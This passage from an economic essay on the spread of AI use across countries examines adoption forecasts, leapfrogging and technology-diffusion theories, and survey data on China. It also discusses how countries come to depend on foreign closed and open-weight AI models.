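Two months later, Anthropic added data from February 2026 and changed its forecast to between five and nine years. The forecast is five years if states are weighted differently and nine if they are weighted equally. If "roughly equal" still means closing 90% of the gap, nine years implies a β of about 0.94. At that β, a state that uses Claude at twice the rate expected from its population would still use it at about 1.7 times the expected rate a year later, compared with 1.5 times at the earlier β of 0.89.

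The original forecast can't be fully tested until at least late 2027, but at the first test the Gini coefficient had fallen more slowly than the forecast's fastest version required. Use did become more even across states, as the forecast predicted. The five states with the highest use per person saw their share of it fall from 30% in August to 24% in February. If use per person were equal in every state, their share would be about 10%.

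Among countries, by contrast, use became more concentrated. The twenty with the highest use accounted for 48% of use per person in February, up from 45%, after little change between August and November.

The rise could be temporary. Students in some countries were on a break during the week Anthropic sampled. Coursework's share of conversations fell by 12 percentage points in those countries, compared with 5 points where most students were in term. Because coursework makes up more of Claude's use in poorer countries, school holidays there could have lowered their totals. Anthropic was also advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final, and the advertisements brought in many first-time users, presumably most of them American.

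There is also good reason not to apply the American estimate to the world, because the model assumes that every place is heading for the same level of use. That is plausible for Ohio and California, which share a language, a currency and similar internet service and differ mainly in the jobs people do, but much less so for Burundi and Norway. A country with a lower limit could approach it quickly and still be far behind other countries.

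### A prediction that would come true anyway

Microsoft made a looser prediction in January 2026 that the next billion AI users may come from the Global South. Its estimates imply that the world gained about 130 million users over the following two quarters, about two-thirds of them in the South.

But the South is so populous that it already had about two-thirds of all users. It could supply most of the next billion users while the North kept the same lead in the share of people using AI. Microsoft also gave no date. To predict leapfrogging, a forecaster would have to name a share of the population, a deadline and the richer country to be overtaken.

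### Choosing a comparison by how it spread

Adoption of different technologies can follow the same S-shaped curve for different reasons. Mobile payments spread partly through network effects, which chatbots mostly lack, so chatbot adoption depends more on how many people find them good enough and cheap enough.

Mobile payments are a better guide to AI agents that shop, because businesses must accept the agents' orders just as they had to accept the payments. For AI that requires a firm to reorganise, the closer parallel is electric motors in American factories, and a forecaster should expect a long delay between buying the technology and benefiting from it. For a voice service that works on any handset and takes little effort to use, the closer parallel is the mobile phone itself.

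The choice of country matters as much. Using M-PESA in Kenya as the model for poor countries means picking one of the fastest cases in hindsight. Across Sub-Saharan Africa, the share of adults using mobile money accounts rose from 12% in 2014 to 33% in 2021. Its log-odds rose by 0.18 a year, compared with 0.25 for AI in the Global South over the past year. At the slower rate, AI use in the South would reach 28.8% in 16 quarters instead of 12. Even this comparison is rough, because the Global South also includes much of Asia and Latin America.

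Forecasts for the whole world can go wrong in the same way. AI User Share is now 18.8% worldwide. If it kept rising at the past year's speed, with a ceiling of 100%, it would reach 50% in about five and a half years. At South Korea's speed it would take just over two years, and at Norway's almost nine. South Korea's growth had several causes, and most countries won't have all of them at once.

### When users gain experience and the product changes

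A forecast of how many people will use AI does not show how much they will benefit from it. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 4 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a conversation that Claude judged successful, after controlling for country, task and model. The earlier users were also 7 points more likely to be using Claude for work.

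If practice explains this, a country whose people start three years late will still be behind in depth when it catches up in reach. But the first people to try Claude may have been more skilled to begin with, and those who found it useless had probably left by the time Anthropic measured. In that case, a late start matters less. Anthropic can't yet separate these explanations.

How deeply firms use AI needs its own forecast, based on a measure such as the share using AI agents. The World Bank's 2026 survey of firms measures the gap between developing countries and the United States at one date. Only a second round of the same questions could show whether the gap is closing, and how fast.

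A single logistic curve also assumes that the product stays the same or at least improves steadily, but AI has changed too much for that assumption to hold. Microsoft reports that models' accuracy on professional exams in Japanese rose from about 51% to over 90%. A straight line through Japan's two estimates for 2025 would have predicted an AI User Share of 21.5% in the second quarter of 2026, but the actual estimate was 24.7%. Better Japanese can't fully explain the difference, since growth sped up in most places. Still, a better model can raise the ceiling on adoption as well as its speed by making AI useful to people who had tried it and given up.

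Forecasters could allow for unequal speeds by projecting separate adoption curves, one for chatbots that answer questions and others for agents that carry out tasks. Chatbot adoption might level off in rich countries just as agent adoption begins to climb. Someone who saw only the total could mistake the pause for the limit of AI adoption.

The units used to measure adoption can also change. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude's use was shifting from conversations towards long tasks carried out by agents, and that it had changed its methods in response. The median blog post takes 13 exchanges in Anthropic's chat and office apps, but a single instruction in Claude Code, its programming tool. A count of messages would show a steep fall in use when someone switched from the apps to Claude Code, even if they produced the same post.

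Anthropic found that coding was moving out of the Claude app and into Claude Code and other software, which the country index for the app doesn't cover. This could distort comparisons between countries. Coding makes up an unusually large share of India's use of Claude, so India's index could fall because its programmers had moved to more powerful tools. A forecaster who extended that trend would predict that India was falling behind, even though its use was getting deeper.

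## What unequal speeds mean for competition between countries

Han and Wang's model explains how a poorer country can have more users of a technology than a richer one, but not whether that country then gains wealth or power. Economists and political scientists have two theories about that. One shows how a leading country can lose its lead when a new technology arrives, and the other holds that power goes to the countries that spread a technology widely, whether or not they invented it.

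### How a leading country loses its place

Britain overtook the Netherlands, and the United States later overtook Britain, even though practice makes an industry more productive and should help a country that leads in manufacturing pull further ahead. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) suggests that this can happen because people who have mastered an old technology can be less productive with a new one at first.

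Their model has two countries, Britain and America, with equal workforces and two goods, food and manufactures. Workers in both countries are equally good at producing food. In manufacturing, a country's productivity rises with its total output to date, quickly at first and then slowly, and other countries don't benefit from its experience. People spend more than half their income on manufactures.

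Suppose consumers spend 60% of their income on manufactured goods. Britain has more experience, so it makes all the manufactured goods and America grows all the food. British workers then earn 60% of the world's income, say $15 a day each, and American workers earn 40%, or $10 a day each. A British worker makes 10 units a day, so each unit costs $1.50.

Now someone invents a method with which a beginner can make 8 units a day. A British firm that switched would pay $1.88 a unit, so it keeps the old method. An American firm pays $1.25 and can undercut the British. In general, the poorer country adopts the method when

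new productivity / leader's old productivity > lower wage / higher wage,

which here is 0.8 against 0.67. American workers then gain experience while the British, who have little left to learn about the old method, stand almost still. The table continues the example, with British productivity fixed at 10.

| Stage | American output per worker | British wage as a multiple of the American wage | Who makes manufactures |
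|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 5, old method | 1.5 | Britain |
| Just after it | 8, new method | 1.25 | Both |
| After some practice | 12 | 0.83 | Both |
| After more practice | 16 | 0.67 | America |

British firms might foresee this and still not switch. In this model, all firms in a country share the experience that any of them gains, so each does better by waiting for the others to learn first, and they all wait. Brezis and colleagues note that a government could pay firms to switch early.

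The historical figures cited fit the pattern. In 1700, Dutch output per person was about 50% higher than Britain's, and by 1820 it was 12% lower. The Dutch led in shipping, banking and trade, and had little reason to take up cotton spinning. But these figures show only that Britain overtook the Netherlands, and other causes could have produced the same result.

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for this kind of leapfrogging. AI seems to meet two of them, since wages differ greatly between countries and the technology has a lot of room to improve. It fits the other two less well. One requires that experienced producers find the new technology unproductive at first, but early AI tools saved programmers and office workers in rich countries a great deal of time. The other requires that experience with the old technology be of little use with the new one, but firms with more digital technology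 tend to adopt AI sooner.

Low wages make AI less worth buying, because it mostly saves wages. In the model, by contrast, low wages make a new method cheaper to use, because labour is the only cost.

The theory may fit better where established firms have to reorganise and new ones don't. Even then, a poorer country would keep any lead its new firms gained only if their experience stayed in the country. Much of that experience spreads abroad through consultants, published research and shared software.

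### Ding's case for spreading technology widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in a 2024 book that great powers rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economies faster than their rivals do. The usual account is that they rise by dominating new industries, such as cotton or chemicals. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate Ding's book with him in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

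Ding thinks the difference comes from what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the first industrial revolution, British mechanics' institutes held evening lectures, and machinery spread through many industries. In the second, Germany had the most celebrated chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts widely and used basic chemical processes in more industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics, but computers spread further through the American economy.

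Japan is the hardest case for a theory based on leading industries to explain. In 1993, Brezis and colleagues thought Japan might be overtaking the United States, but it never did.

David Kang, one of the reviewers, has a simpler explanation. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher income per person to match the American economy. China has four times America's population, so it would need only a quarter of America's income per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan's challenge was real. In the early 1990s, Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%.

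Those two percentages can't be based on the same prices. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85% of American output per person would give it only about 43% of total American output. By that measure, Kang's objection is stronger than Ding allows, at least for Japan.

Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, and that the benefits take decades, longer than most politicians plan for. Ding answers that patents offer some early evidence, because researchers can count how many fields mention a technology in their patents. He adds that leaders can at least avoid harmful policies, such as turning away Chinese students who would become AI engineers in America. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify, before the results are known, which kinds of training work. Otherwise, any country that spread a technology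 successfully will seem to have had the right schools.

Ding expects the United States to do better than China with AI because it is better placed to train people who can apply it across the economy. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he also argues that China is much worse at spreading technology than most people think.

The United States ranks 21st in AI User Share, although Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* describes it as the world leader in AI innovation. The rank is weaker evidence against this forecast than it may seem, because most of the economies ahead of the United States, such as Singapore and Ireland, are too small to become great powers however many of their people use chatbots. Ding's theory also concerns productivity across the economy, which depends more on how firms use AI than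 on how many people have tried it. Ding cares most about the comparison with China.

### Better figures for China

Microsoft estimated that 15.4% of working-age people in China and 26.3% in the United States used AI in the first half of 2025, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). China's internet research centre, CNNIC, asks people directly and finds far more users. The last two rows of the table come from two Xinhua articles, *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) and *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

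| Date | Users of generative AI in China | Share of the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.6% |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% |
| June 2026 | over 700 million | over 50% |

CNNIC's count for June 2025 is more than three times what Microsoft's percentage implies. This is probably partly because Microsoft's data is missing Doubao users, and it may also be because a survey can include people who use AI only occasionally. The Chinese government also has a target for AI use, so CNNIC, as a government research centre, has a stake in the result.

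Surveys are best compared with other surveys. The newsletter China Innovation Watch (2026) put AI use in December 2025 at 54.6% in the United States and 42.8% in China. But the American figure appears to cover only adults under 65, while the Chinese figure is a share of the whole population. China has about 980 million people aged 15 to 64. If nine in ten of its 602 million users were in that group, 55% of working-age Chinese people were using AI, almost the same share as in the United States. On this evidence, the large American lead in Microsoft's data is probably a measurement error.

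Figures for Chinese businesses are less consistent. 央视新闻's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026), from China's state broadcaster, reports CNNIC's finding that just over 30% of larger manufacturers used AI by June 2026. But according to China Innovation Watch, officials have cited a market research estimate that the share of industrial firms using AI had already risen from 9.6% to 47.5% within a year. The two sources must define either firms or AI use differently. Victor Seow, another of Ding's reviewers, asks what counts as successful uptake and by whose measure, questions that don't yet have a good answer for Chinese firms.

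Among individual Chinese users, 76% ask AI questions, but only 32.5% use it for work summaries, minutes or presentations. So China may have caught up with the United States in how widely AI is used, and Ding's forecast about productivity could still prove correct.

### Using AI without owning it

Ding's examples are mostly machines that users could buy. An American factory kept its electric motors even if the maker went bankrupt. A firm that subscribes to a chatbot has to keep paying, and the supplier can change the price, the terms or the model at any time.

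Mobile money was largely a local business. Vodafone took a share of Safaricom's profits, but Kenyan shopkeepers earned commissions and Kenya's central bank could set the conditions. Most of the advanced AI models, by contrast, come from companies in the United States and China. If a firm in Nairobi pays $20 a month for one of them, the money goes abroad, apart from tax and anything a local reseller keeps. People on free plans send no money abroad, and the supplier pays for their computing.

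A country can still gain a lot from a technology that others own. In the model of Brezis and colleagues, the country that only grows food benefits as the other gets better at manufacturing, because manufactured goods become cheaper. If people spend 60% of their income on these goods, doubling manufacturing productivity multiplies real wages in both countries by 2^0.6, an increase of about 52%. Workers in the food-growing country still earn two-thirds as much as those in the other.

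That result depends on competition between manufacturers, which forces them to pass their savings on to customers. Suppose an AI service costs an accounting firm in Accra $240 a year and saves it $1,000 a year before that fee, and a rival supplier offers an equally good service at the same price. Moving the firm's records and retraining its staff would cost $300. Over three years, the current supplier can charge up to $100 a year more than its rival before the firm would save money by switching. The firm would still be $660 a year better off than without AI. Without a rival, the supplier could raise the price to nearly $1,000 a year and keep almost the whole benefit.

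Losing access could do much more harm than a price rise, especially to a hospital or tax office that had reorganised its work around AI. The supplier's government may make that decision instead of the supplier. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped it in May before it took effect, but countries planning data centres had seen how quickly the US government could disrupt their plans.

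The countries that make AI depend on others too. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a 2026 review of Ding's book of the same name, describes President Biden celebrating the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's Arizona factory and suggests that no company is more important to the structure of the world economy. China is trying to reduce its dependence. CNNIC reports that it has put into use a cluster of 100,000 AI processors with Chinese chips, storage and networking. More than 90% of Chinese users choose a domestic model first, according to China Daily's *Generative AI users in China reach 515 million by June 2025* (2025).

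### What open-weight models change

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. DeepSeek releases its models this way, under a licence that lets others adapt and sell them. A company in Nairobi can keep a copy, train it further on Swahili and run it even if DeepSeek shuts down or the Chinese government forbids further exports.

Running an open model is harder than downloading it. CNNIC reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies have released open models with around a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, such a model takes up about 500 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. The Nairobi company would need expensive imported chips and reliable electricity, or would have to rent a data centre. It would also depend on the developer for better versions, and the developer might not release the next one.

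A company that rents is still freer than one that subscribes to a closed model, because several data centres can run the same open model. If one raises its price, the company can move to another and keep the model its staff are used to. In the example from Accra, that could remove most of the $300 cost of switching.

People who use DeepSeek's own chatbot get little of this protection. The model runs on DeepSeek's servers, so the company can see their questions and could start charging them, just as OpenAI could with ChatGPT.

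### The contest for users in poorer countries

DeepSeek does best where American companies are absent. At the end of 2025, Microsoft put DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, all places where American services face restrictions. In Israel and South Korea, where people had good alternatives, hardly anyone used it. These differences may reflect which chatbots people could get more than which they preferred.

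Competition in Africa is more open. Cloud Wars gives DeepSeek's share as 11% to 20% across large parts of the continent, and EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* mentions Ethiopia and Uganda among its stronger markets. Where 10% of working-age people use AI, that share would mean only 1% or 2% of working-age people use DeepSeek. Despite Huawei's promotion of DeepSeek, most African AI users still seem to choose other tools.

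A chatbot's market share leaves out local apps that run on an open model, and those apps may matter more in the long run. Bright Simons of IMANI, a Ghanaian think tank, thinks Africans can afford only open models, either Llama, from the American company Meta, or Chinese ones. Coinlive's *China Surges Ahead In AI Race With DeepSeek* quotes him saying many now go to the Chinese tools first. China Innovation Watch estimates that DeepSeek's V3.2 model costs about a twenty-fifth as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A task that costs 50 cents on GPT-5.4 would cost about 2 cents on V3.2. For an employer who pays a clerk $1 an hour, that difference could decide whether AI is worth using.

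By September 2026, CNNIC had reported that the six most-used models on a global ranking were all Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). CCTV News (央视新闻) doesn't name the ranking, but its wording suggests that the ranking counts the requests software sends to each model. Such rankings often cover only one service that resells many models, so they miss companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. A few programs that send millions of requests can also outweigh a whole country of people typing questions. The result is good evidence that developers like cheap Chinese models, but it doesn't show that poorer countries have chosen them.

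The American government has responded mainly by promoting exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme, with federal financing, to sell complete packages of American AI abroad, including chips, data centres, models and applications. These packages are better suited to governments that want data centres than to students who want free chatbots. In August 2025 OpenAI released open-weight models, which compete more directly with DeepSeek's.

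Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argues that private investment won't be enough to compete with subsidised Chinese companies, and wants development banks and governments to help pay for AI in poorer countries. Microsoft would probably win some of that business. But the electricity and data centres he wants funded could be useful whoever supplies the models, as long as the contracts don't tie a country to one company.

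### Whether fast adopters gain or become captive

History supports adopting technology quickly, whoever owns it. Japanese factories electrified with borrowed technology, and American industry made wide use of chemistry, a field Germany led. A country that waits until it has its own advanced model gives up years of benefits and may never build one. Now is also a good time for customers to bargain, because American and Chinese suppliers are competing for users and charge many of them nothing.

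The danger is that the free period ends after schools and offices already rely on one product. Brezis and colleagues' model suggests another disadvantage, because experience builds up where production takes place. Companies in California and Hangzhou learn how to make better AI models each year, while their customers learn only how to use them. Ding would reply that earlier powers grew rich by knowing how to use a technology well.

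A country's exposure to foreign AI suppliers depends partly on what its own companies build. A phone company that resells a foreign chatbot has little to offer if the supplier starts selling directly to customers. The tutoring service Rori is in a better position because it has its own scripted lessons. If the large model it uses became too expensive, Rori's developers could probably connect the lessons to another model, and children could keep texting the same number.
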